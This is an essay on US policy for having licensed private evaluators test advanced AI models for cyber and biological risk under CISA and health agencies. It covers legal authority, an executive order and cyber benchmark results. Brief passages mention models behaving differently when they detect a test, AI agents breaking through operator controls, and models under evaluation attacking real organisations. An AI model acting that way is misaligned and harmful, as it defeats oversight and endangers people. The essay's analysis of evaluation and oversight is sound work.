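# Delegating AI risk evaluation to sector regulators: private evaluators for cybersecurity and biological risk under US federal agencies

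## Agencies, private evaluators and developers: who does what

Delegating AI risk evaluation to sector regulators is a proposal for how the United States would test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Private evaluators, meaning companies or nonprofits independent of the model's developer, would do the testing. Federal agencies that already deal with the hazard in question would license the evaluators, check their work and compare their results. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would do this for cyberattacks, and the federal health agencies would do it for biological weapons and dangerous pathogens. CISA is a regulator only in a loose sense, since it mostly advises and assists and has few powers to compel anyone.

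No federal scheme of this kind is in force. The existing pieces are a small testing office in the Commerce Department, a handful of private evaluators who work with developers (the companies that build the models) largely on the developers' terms, and a body of theory about regulating through third parties.

### The vocabulary of testing

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards work. In a cyber evaluation, testers might give the model software with a known flaw and count how often it writes a working attack. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), a study of the government bodies that test AI models, lists cyber, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous capabilities and the effectiveness of safeguards among the subjects of safety evaluations.

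*AI Model Registries* (2024) uses "security evaluation" for a search for weaknesses that would let outsiders break into a model, misuse it or get its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Private evaluators under CISA would mainly do a different job, testing whether a model could help someone break into, for example, a hospital's network.

Red-teaming is testing in which people try to get harmful help from a model, as an attacker would. A biological red-teamer might pose as a vaccine researcher or split a forbidden question into ten innocent-looking ones.

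Elicitation is the effort and tools an evaluator uses to bring out a model's full ability. A model that fails a hacking exercise on one attempt without tools may pass when given a command line, fifty attempts and instructions from someone familiar with how it responds. Safeguards can also hide a model's ability, because a model that refuses to answer looks less able than it is. Weak elicitation can therefore easily produce a false pass, in which a model is reported to be below a danger threshold that it actually exceeds.

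Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with only the other tools available to them. To measure it, an evaluator might give one group of novices a search engine and another group the same search engine plus the model, then have both groups attempt a harmless laboratory task that stands in for a dangerous one. The uplift is the difference in performance between the groups. A model that can repeat a virology textbook may score very well on an exam but provide no uplift, since the novices could find the same information without it.

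A risk threshold is the level of capability or uplift at which a model needs stronger safeguards or a delayed release. A cyber threshold could be the point where a model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. Testing whether a model has reached a threshold is technical work, but choosing the threshold is only partly technical, and much of the dispute over private evaluators is about who should choose it.

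### Regulating through a third party

In direct regulation an agency writes a rule, inspects the company and penalises it for a breach. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017), in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, write this as a relation between a regulator and its target, R → T, and then put an intermediary between the two:

R → I → T

The intermediary can be almost any actor that works with the regulator, directly or indirectly, to change what the target does, such as an auditing firm, a charity that sets fair-trade standards or another public body. In sector delegation, the regulator (R) is CISA or a health agency, the intermediary (I) is the private evaluator and the target (T) is the developer.

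A regulator uses an intermediary to supply what it lacks, usually expertise, staff to do the monitoring, or the trust of people who distrust the government or the industry. *About this issue* (2017), the American Academy of Political and Social Science's overview of the volume in which the model appeared, describes intermediaries as assisting regulators, targets or both. An evaluator that helps a developer repair its safeguards before release is doing useful work, but it also gains a client to which it is reluctant to give a failing result. *Enriching the RIT framework*, a follow-up article by Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, stresses that intermediaries pursue diverse goals and that it matters how they are selected, and by whom.

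Congress would have to instruct the agency, the agency would license the evaluator, and the evaluator would test the developer's model. The evaluator would then report its findings to the agency, which would report to Congress. Information can be lost at each step. The developer may supply a less dangerous version of the model than the one it sells, the evaluator may soften a finding, and the agency may have no staff able to detect either problem.

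### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of the developer Anthropic turned the intermediary into a market. They released their design as a preprint in December 2019, a few months after OpenAI released the language model GPT-2. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, set out the mature version. (Clark's employer would be among the companies that such a market regulates.)

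The government sets an outcome but not the method for achieving it. The outcome may be a number, such as a ceiling on the accident rate of self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety. To get a licence, a private regulator has to show that its method achieves the outcome. The government licenses several private regulators in each field. Companies must by law hire one of them, but they may choose which and may later switch. The government also audits the results. In banking, for example, it could randomly sample transactions from one private regulator's clients to see how much money laundering the regulator had missed. It can restrict, suspend or withdraw the licence of a private regulator that does badly.

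In this design, private regulators compete on cost and efficiency rather than strictness, because the licence sets the quality they must all meet. This works only if the government can measure quality. Otherwise, a private regulator can win customers by being lenient, which defeats the purpose of the market. The problem is harder for cyber and biological risk than for most of Hadfield and Clark's examples. Car accidents are frequent and easy to count, but attacks with engineered pathogens are too rare to judge an evaluator by, so a supervising agency would have to find careless evaluators some other way, such as by repeating a sample of their tests.

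Hadfield and Clark propose the market as a remedy for two failings in current AI policy. One is the "technical deficit", the lack of technical detail about what an AI system must do. Canada's toy rules specify the angle at which a tester holds a sample of a doll's fabric, how many seconds the flame touches it, and how far and how fast the flame may travel. Nothing comparable exists for an AI system that is supposed to be "robust" or "fair". Under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, a business must adopt a policy and objectives and assess its impacts, but it decides the technical content itself. A Chinese standard is more specific and requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse. This shows that an authority can set a numerical threshold, but a refusal rate does not measure uplift, meaning how much the remaining answers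 would help an attacker.

Hadfield and Clark use the term "democratic deficit" to mean that governments leave political choices about AI to private actors who are not accountable to voters. Their chief example is the standards body, which sells its documents and whose technical committees consist mostly of engineers employed by the companies that will adopt the standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the fourteen AI standards available in 2022, under a licence that forbade sharing them. They do not object to all private standards. When the Franklin Institute, a private body, drew up safety standards for steam boilers in 1836, little democratic oversight was necessary because everyone agreed that riverboats should not explode.

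Cyber and biological misuse are close to the boiler end of that range, since hardly anyone thinks a model should help build a biological weapon. But a model that helps a would-be attacker will often help a vaccine researcher too, so somebody has to decide how much uplift to attackers justifies withholding the model from researchers. By Hadfield and Clark's reasoning, a public body should make that decision, even if a private evaluator does all the measuring.

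Sector delegation keeps most of Hadfield and Clark's design but gives the private party less power. Their private regulators may write their own requirements and, with the government's authorisation, collect fines, while a private evaluator only tests and reports. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends a similar limit for independent verification organizations, which are licensed expert bodies. They should verify whether an AI tool meets specified requirements, within a defined boundary, but should not decide for themselves which risks call for regulation.

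There is less agreement on how much the evaluator should examine. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that testing single models is not enough, because harm can also come from a model that a company uses only internally, or from a stolen one. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including its information security and how it makes safety decisions. A scheme of cyber tests under one agency and biological tests under another would cover only part of that, but it would be much easier to specify, which is an advantage when no scheme exists.

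The market model has two limits here. First, it needs enough customers to sustain competition, and Hadfield and Clark concede that a field with only two or three companies is unlikely to support several private regulators. A handful of developers make the most advanced American models, so even a successful evaluator would have few clients and would depend heavily on each one. Second, the model relies on the government to supervise the evaluators diligently. Hadfield and Clark cite two cases in which private parties did the checking and public oversight was inadequate. The credit rating agencies worked without formal government oversight in the 2008 financial crisis, and the Federal Aviation Administration's supervision of Boeing was underfunded before the 737 MAX crashes.

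### What a sector regulator adds

Hadfield and Clark say little about which part of a government should do the licensing. Sector delegation gives the task to an agency that already has experts in the hazard. The most obvious advantage is that staff who investigate intrusions or outbreaks already know how to recognize them. The agency also receives information about threats, some of it classified, that a private evaluator would never see, which it can use to steer tests towards the attacks that real adversaries attempt. It also has working relations with the people who would need a warning. For example, if an evaluator finds that a new model can break a common type of industrial controller, the operators of power stations and waterworks should hear of it before the model goes on sale.

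Under a voluntary arrangement outlined in Lawfare, developers would show models with new capabilities to the Commerce Department's testers. CISA's director could then fund an effort to help public and private organizations take precautions.

The published argument for CISA supports only part of this case. CyberScoop reports a proposal by Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov to put the agency in charge of cybersecurity for the AI sector, citing its statutory mission, its experience with eight other critical infrastructure sectors and its background in cross-sector problems. These are good reasons to expect CISA to reach the right people quickly. But Kelly and Maksimov are concerned with attacks on AI companies and their infrastructure, and protecting a data centre takes different skills from judging whether a test has revealed everything a model can do. On the biological side, even Hadfield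 and Clark rely on a health agency, since their sample licensing principle for bioweapons red-teaming takes its classes of toxins from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

The first doubt about the whole idea is that experts on a hazard may not know how to test AI. A virologist can say whether a model's answer about a pathogen is correct and whether it is dangerous. She may not know whether a better prompt would have drawn out a more dangerous answer, whether the test questions were in the model's training data, or whether thirty attempts were enough. Mistakes on those points can lead to false passes. *AI Model Registries* describes the most advanced models as extremely difficult to evaluate sensitively, because they are so flexible and can do so many things. The British case is a mild warning, since the government decided in 2023 to leave AI to existing regulators and Hadfield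 and Clark still find the technical deficit there.

The evaluator could supply the AI skills and the agency the knowledge of the hazard. Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar among auditors, with subcontracting and consortia where a single organisation lacks part of the expertise. This arrangement seems sound for carrying out a test but incomplete for supervising one, because the agency would be checking the skills it lacks. It would need at least a few AI testers of its own, or a standing arrangement to borrow them from an office that has some.

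The argument from existing staff also depends on those staff still being there. In its review of the agencies that President Trump's June 2026 executive order involves in testing, the Brennan Center reports that the administration has cut CISA's workforce by a third.

### The starting point in late 2026

The federal office that specialises in testing AI models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The present name was in use by October 2026, after an executive order told the executive branch to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Crowell & Moring, *White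 House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Most documents about the office still call it CAISI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes its core work under both earlier names as evaluating models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks.

CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026. CAISI said at the time that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or absent safeguards, which removes one of the main obstacles to eliciting a model's capabilities, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Experts from other parts of the government may take part through an interagency group, the TRAINS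 Taskforce, but the agreements do not give their agencies authority to supervise private evaluators.

These arrangements do not bind developers. As The Next Web points out, companies can withdraw at any time, and the office cannot block a release or compel a company to disclose anything. A developer that found a dangerous capability in its own model could lawfully withhold the model from the testers and still sell it. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the office into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The office has also stopped publishing its findings, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports, so the public learns less from it than before.

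The private evaluators are few and specialised. METR, a nonprofit that grew out of the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, focuses on how far AI systems can carry out long tasks without human help. Apollo Research looks mainly for deception, such as a model behaving differently when it detects a test. In 2023, Anthropic hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to study and red-team how its models might speed up work on biological weapons. Deloitte bought Gryphon the following year. SecureBio, a nonprofit, also tests models' knowledge of biology, and the company Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests their skill at cyberattacks.

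These organisations depend on what developers let them see. Brundage and colleagues find that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. Developers usually grant further access under a private contract, and they can substantially influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what the evaluator publishes. The paper defines four assurance levels, with auditors relying less on the company's word at each higher level. The best current practice reaches level one, and levels three and four are not yet feasible.

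Developers may soon hire more outside examiners. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that at a December meeting the companies agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the year, and to aim for a review by an independent committee of the board by 31 January 2027. Such an auditor would differ from a private evaluator only in how it is supervised. The accord is not a licensing scheme, and as of early November, according to ABC News, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

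## What federal law lets an agency hand to a private evaluator

A federal scheme for private evaluators needs the legal power to make developers submit models for testing, to license the evaluators, and to act on a bad result, for instance by delaying a release. CISA and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) have almost none of this power over AI developers today. Congress could grant it, but the courts limit how much government power a private body may exercise, which affects how much legal weight an evaluator's verdict can carry.

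### What CISA and HHS can do now

CISA works mainly under the Homeland Security Act of 2002, which Congress amended in 2018 to give the agency its present form. The act lets CISA gather and share information about threats and help organisations that want help. It does not require a software company to show CISA an unreleased product. Congress has since given CISA some narrow powers to compel private companies. A 2021 law lets it subpoena records to identify the owners of internet-connected equipment with a known weakness, so that it can warn them. A 2022 law directs CISA to require critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents after they happen.

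Reports specifically about AI models remain voluntary. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), issued in October, sets out ten optional practices for handling an AI agent that takes significant actions nobody instructed it to take and breaks through its operator's controls. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, companies should meet any existing duty to report cyber incidents to CISA, and may choose to send the AI-specific details to CAISSI and the NSA. The agencies also recommend that companies have independent evaluators check their controls, but do not provide for licensing those evaluators.

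CISA can issue binding orders only to civilian federal agencies. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 lets its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, issue these orders, called "binding operational directives." In 2017 the department used one to make agencies remove antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. If a model failed a cyber evaluation, CISA could probably issue a similar directive telling agencies to stop using it, but the developer could still sell it to everyone else.

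HHS has much stronger powers, but they cover other things. Under the Public Health Service Act, it regulates laboratories that hold listed pathogens, but these select agent rules do not cover AI models. Section 361 of the act is broader and allows regulations to stop communicable diseases from spreading between states. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used it to ban evictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021), the Supreme Court refused to let the ban continue, reasoning that Congress meant the section to authorize measures like those it lists, such as fumigation and pest extermination. Compulsory software testing would be hard to justify as a measure of that kind.

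The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of HHS, can require evidence about a medical device before it goes on sale. Software can count as a device under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, depending on its intended use, such as diagnosing or treating disease. A general-purpose model does not qualify just because it can provide detailed information about virology.

Neither agency has a statute for licensing AI evaluators, though the FDA does something similar for medical devices. Under section 523 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, it accredits private reviewers, who examine applications for some lower-risk devices and recommend a decision. The FDA then has 30 days to make its own decision. For AI, an agency could probably publish a list of evaluators it considers competent without waiting for Congress. Developers would not have to hire from the list, and an evaluator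 removed from it could keep working.

### Ball and Frazier's voluntary route

To require testing before Congress acts, a president would have to find the power in an existing statute. Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, and Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, looked for one in *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier 2026), in May 2026, when the White House was considering a review system for new models. They quickly dismiss the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934 because courts would probably not accept so broad a use of either. They take the Defense Production Act of 1950 more seriously because President Biden relied on it for a 2023 order on AI testing, which President Trump rescinded in 2025.

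The Defense Production Act lets the government require manufacturers to fill its defence orders first (Title I) and subsidise the production of critical goods (Title III). Title VII includes a power to gather information from companies, which is the closest the Act comes to a testing power. Ball and Frazier read it as a supporting provision, meant for inspecting books and records to find weak points in defence supply chains. That reading does not easily cover making a developer hand over a model for testing. Their review, which they call preliminary, leaves some room for a narrower demand. A developer's existing test results are records, so an order to produce them would be easier to defend than an order to let an outsider run new tests.

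Ball and Frazier therefore propose a "kick the tires" period that developers would agree to. A developer would give its model to the Commerce Department's testing office, now CAISI, two or three weeks before general release. If the office found that the model would expose infrastructure, governments or companies to attack, it would tell CISA immediately. CISA would then consider whether a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently", the condition in the Homeland Security Act for opening the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund. A significant incident is one likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, the economy, or public health and safety, among other things. The fund can help public and private bodies by paying for vulnerability assessments, malware analysis, searches for intruders and stronger network protection.

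For example, if a developer planned to release a model with strong hacking skills days before an election, local election offices could get help under this arrangement before the release instead of answering rumours afterwards. The proposal needs no new law, and private evaluators could do part of the testing under contract.

The legal trigger may be harder to satisfy than Ball and Frazier suggest. They think mass release of a model like Anthropic's Mythos would probably qualify, because the UK's AI Security Institute found that it could carry out, with some reliability, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people 20 hours. That is good evidence that attacks will become easier, but not evidence of a *specific* incident, and a general rise in risk over the following year is hardly imminent. By statute, the Secretary of Homeland Security must also make the declaration, in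 consultation with the National Cyber Director, so CISA's director could only recommend it.

A greater weakness is that if the developer declines, CAISSI has no model to test and CISA has no finding to act on. Ball and Frazier answer that developers have good reasons to agree, since they would avoid blame for an attack that testing might have prevented and would help to prevent a compulsory regime. The second reason is weaker than it looks because, by their own account, the President probably cannot impose such a regime. The threat therefore depends on how likely Congress is to legislate. The developers that most need testing, those that are careless or in a hurry to beat a competitor, have the least reason to agree.

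Even with full cooperation, the money and advice go to the potential victims of an attack. The developer can release the model on schedule whatever the testers find. The route also has no biological equivalent, since the fund pays for defending computer networks.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 four weeks after Ball and Frazier's article appeared. An early draft would have made review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, and a later draft would have given the government 90 days of access to a model. The final order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes review voluntary and allows up to 30 days of access.

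Section 3 gave three officials 60 days to set up the testing system: the Secretary of the Treasury, the Secretary of War acting through the director of the NSA, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the director of CISA. Their first task was to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models exceed the threshold, after consulting CISA's director and several others.

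The officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A participating developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. This early release may come well before the public can use the model. The partners' role is to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. A private evaluator might conceivably become a partner, but the order does not provide for private testing or for licensing anyone to do it.

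Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so agencies cannot draw compulsory powers from the order itself. It does not repeal any power an agency has by statute, and it could not stop Congress from creating one. Under section 5, the order also gives no one a right to sue the government. A developer that thought the NSA had wrongly designated its model, or had been careless with its secrets, would have to sue under some other law.

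The testing provisions cover only cyber capabilities, and the order mentions neither biological risk nor HHS. The three officials may coordinate with "other agencies, as appropriate", which could include HHS, but HHS would then be helping to measure hacking ability. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but could not hack would fall below the threshold.

The first layer of controls in September's voluntary White House Accord is company monitoring for risks that include biosecurity and chemical threats, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The external auditor is supposed to check those controls, but the accord gives HHS no part in choosing or supervising the auditor.

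### What the government issued, and what it kept secret

The 60 days ended on 1 August 2026. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. The framework was not classified, but the White House did not publish it.

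Accounts differ on how much the developers knew. Constantin reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cited people familiar with the plans who said that those three companies and Meta had not seen the details ahead of a briefing on 4 August. Both accounts could be true if the draft was incomplete or changed later. Semafor also reported, without attribution, that the framework was expected to resemble the evaluations already under way. If it did, the order may have changed the paperwork more than how the testing was done.

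The framework was still confidential as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. The public learns about reviews from the companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive".

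Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a published cyber benchmark could help attackers and would let developers train their models to the test. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a critique from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) accepts the need for targeted restrictions but sees no good reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the evaluators are competent or whether a company's political standing affected the outcome. The secrecy also creates a practical problem for private evaluators, because one without a security clearance could measure a model's hacking skill but could not tell whether the model had crossed the government's threshold.

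The effect of a refusal is also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out, or if 30 days prove too short to find the risks. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects some informal pressure to join, because voluntary schemes with wide participation tend to become standards that everyone is expected to meet. A court might eventually treat a developer that skipped the review as careless, which would give developers a reason to participate, but only after someone had been harmed and sued.

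The administration has also acted more forcefully. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and Londoño writes of export controls on the company's Fable and Mythos models. The Commerce Department ordinarily handles export controls on commercial technology, so the precedent does not help CISA or HHS. Export controls are also a poor substitute for a rule about releases, because they are meant to keep technology from foreign users and do not require the government to publish a threshold or let an independent evaluator test the model first.

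President Trump's interagency Super Intelligence Force may recommend something firmer. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group's charter covers biosecurity and proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of security breaches and hacking incidents. The group's report is due within 120 days. A duty to notify would be much weaker than a duty to submit to testing.

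### How much power Congress can give a private body

Several bills in Congress would make some testing compulsory. Such a law could give CISA and HHS the powers they now lack, but it would have to respect the private nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional rule against handing government power to private parties. The doctrine is old and rather loosely defined, and most of it comes from disputes over coal, telephone service and horse racing.

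In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let coal producers and miners set binding wages and hours for their whole industry once enough of both groups agreed. The Court objected especially that the law gave this power to private persons whose interests might be opposed to those of the businesses they were regulating.

The Court upheld Congress's second attempt in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940). Boards of coal producers still proposed minimum prices, but a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The boards were subordinate to the commission, which set the prices. Together, the two cases establish the basic rule that a private body may help a government agency as long as the agency keeps the power to decide.

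*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) applied the rule to a modern programme. Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service in rural areas, schools and libraries. A private nonprofit company runs the fund and estimates how much it will need, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimates to set the rate the companies pay. A federal appeals court had found this unconstitutional, partly because the FCC nearly always accepted the figures. Under FCC rules, the figures took effect if the agency did nothing for 14 days. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three, reasoning that the nonprofit's role was advisory, the FCC had written the rules for its calculations, and the FCC could revise the result.

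This helps the case for private evaluators but does not settle it. The nonprofit's estimates are mostly accounting under detailed instructions. Deciding whether a model has become dangerous takes far more judgment, especially if the testers also choose the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts. A court might therefore want more supervision than the FCC gave.

The horseracing cases are closer to AI evaluation because they involve a private body that investigates and punishes. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 put a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of doping and track safety under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In 2022 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit struck down the act because the FTC could check the Authority's rules for consistency with the act but could not change them. A few weeks later, Congress gave the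 FTC the power to change the rules.

That fixed the rulemaking problem but left a dispute over enforcement. The Authority could open investigations, issue subpoenas and impose penalties, and the FTC reviewed the penalties only afterwards. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit held that this later review was not enough. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits took the opposite view of the amended act. The Sixth reasoned that the FTC could use its new rulemaking power to restrain the Authority in advance. On 30 June 2025 the Supreme Court vacated all three judgments and told the appeals courts to reconsider the cases in light of *Consumers' Research*. The judgments are no longer binding, and the Supreme Court did not decide whether later review is enough.

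This dispute would directly affect Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, because their private regulators may write requirements and collect fines. Using an evaluator that only tests and reports is much easier to defend legally.

### When an agency delegates without asking Congress

Suppose Congress told CISA to assess the cyber risk of new models and did not mention private evaluators. CISA might want to hire some and adopt their conclusions. *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), from the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, limits how much CISA could rely on those evaluators.

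Congress had told the FCC to decide when established telephone companies must let competitors use parts of their networks. The FCC passed much of that decision to state regulators. The court held that an agency head may normally delegate to staff, because Congress can be presumed to allow it, but that delegation to outsiders is presumed improper without clear evidence that Congress authorised it. The court reasoned that outsiders may have different goals from the agency's and that voters cannot tell whom to blame for the outcome. These reasons apply at least as strongly to a private company as to a state government.

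Under the court's ruling, an agency may ask outsiders to gather facts or give advice. It may also make an outsider's approval a condition of its own permission, if there is a reasonable connection between the two decisions. The court's examples of such approval came from state, local and tribal governments, so it is less certain how far this extends to private companies.

Under a general mandate, CISA could therefore hire a private evaluator to run the tests, but letting the evaluator decide the conclusion would be legally risky. A new statute should expressly name private evaluators and describe what they may do. That would remove the problem in *U.S. Telecom*, but the constitutional limit would still apply because it binds Congress too.

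### Reporting evaluators and gatekeeping evaluators

An evaluator could have one of two roles in a compulsory scheme. A reporting evaluator tests the model and sends its findings to the agency, which decides whether the developer may release the model. A gatekeeping evaluator issues a verdict that permits or blocks the release without a decision by the agency.

The gatekeeping role is faster and needs fewer officials. But it is close to what the Court rejected in *Carter Coal*, especially when the evaluator fails a model. A private company would then be stopping another company from selling its product, and the evaluator might well also work for the developer's competitors. If the evaluator passes a model, the developer has no complaint, but a private company has still lifted a legal restriction that Congress imposed to protect the public. It is unclear whether agency review afterwards would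 make the arrangement lawful. The horseracing cases concerned the same question, and a developer with a blocked model worth billions of dollars would litigate it.

The reporting role follows the pattern that the Court approved in *Adkins* and *Consumers' Research*, and it resembles what the FDA's accredited reviewers already do. It also works when the threshold is classified, because the evaluator can report how often the model completed each attack, and officials with clearance can compare those figures with a limit that the evaluator never sees.

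The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends a similar division of roles for Executive Order 14409. It objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money. Federal agencies would keep the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services. The centres would be less commercial than the private evaluators in a licensing scheme, but their legal position would be much the same.

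A private evaluator is an adviser rather than a gatekeeper only if the agency can reject or change its findings before they take effect. Formally approving each finding is not enough. *Consumers' Research* suggests that an agency may use this power rarely and still retain control. But a developer could challenge a blocked release under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires an agency to give sensible reasons for its decisions. The evaluator's failing result would be a weak reason if nobody at the agency could explain how the evaluator reached it.

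The agency would have to choose the risk threshold itself and approve the method before testing starts. It would then need the full record of each test, including the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the model's answers. Someone on its staff must be able to read that record and ask whether better elicitation would have changed the result. The developer should get a chance to dispute an unfavorable finding before the agency decides. The agency would not have to repeat every test, but it should be able to order a repeat when the record looks incomplete.

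That requires staff, and the federal office with the most experience is small. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear this could lead to altered findings. If a political office quietly changed a result, the main evidence of the change would be the record of the evaluator's original finding.

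The statute would also have to specify what happens when the agency misses its deadline. If silence counts as approval, the evaluator's pass takes effect without an official reviewing it, which makes the evaluator the gatekeeper again. If silence blocks the release, an understaffed agency can hold up a safe model indefinitely. A better rule would let the agency extend the deadline once, by a signed order that gives reasons and that the developer can challenge in court. Similarly, the evaluator could report an urgent danger, but only an official could order a short delay.

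## Cybersecurity evaluation under CISA

In a full cyber evaluation, the model attempts isolated hacking tasks, looks for flaws in real software and attacks a simulated network, while red-teamers try to get past its safeguards. CISA knows a lot about real attacks but has little experience of testing models. Whoever supervises these evaluations must also confine them to the test environment, because models under evaluation attacked real organisations in the summer of 2026.

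### Isolated tasks

The simplest cyber test is the capture-the-flag task, a puzzle borrowed from hacking competitions. The evaluator hides a string of characters, the flag, in a small computer system with a known weakness, and the model has to break in and find it. Scoring is easy because the model's answer either matches the flag or doesn't. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has 96 such tasks and uses 70 of them to compare models over time. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), 18 of the 70 suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with at least ten years in the field.

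Before April 2025 no model could complete an expert task. A year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert tasks 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

AISI also converts the scores into a "time horizon". It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per task. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, an estimate from February 2026. Three months earlier AISI's estimate had been eight months. If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every T months, then after t months it is

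H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

Models would go from 16 minutes to eight hours in about 39 months at the slower rate and 23 months at the faster one. An agency that planned its tests around the slower rate would be more than a year late if the faster one held. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have since exceeded both trends.

These tasks are now too easy for the best models. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the suite could not distinguish it from a much stronger model. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

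The private evaluator Irregular hit a similar ceiling with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 percent on short tasks in network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws, but 52 percent on evasion, almost the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An average of the three scores would hide the weakness in evasion, which matters most to a defender. Even perfect scores on separate skills would not prove that a model can combine them into an attack.

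### Flaws in real software

In a capture-the-flag task, the evaluator has planted the flaw, so a solution exists. A more realistic test gives the model ordinary, current software or hardware and a goal whose completion the testers can verify. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite contains 226 challenges of this kind. Astra solved 86 and Sol 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
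| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are predictions that fit the results badly. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. A risk threshold such as "solves Hard challenges" would therefore mean little until someone corrected the labels.

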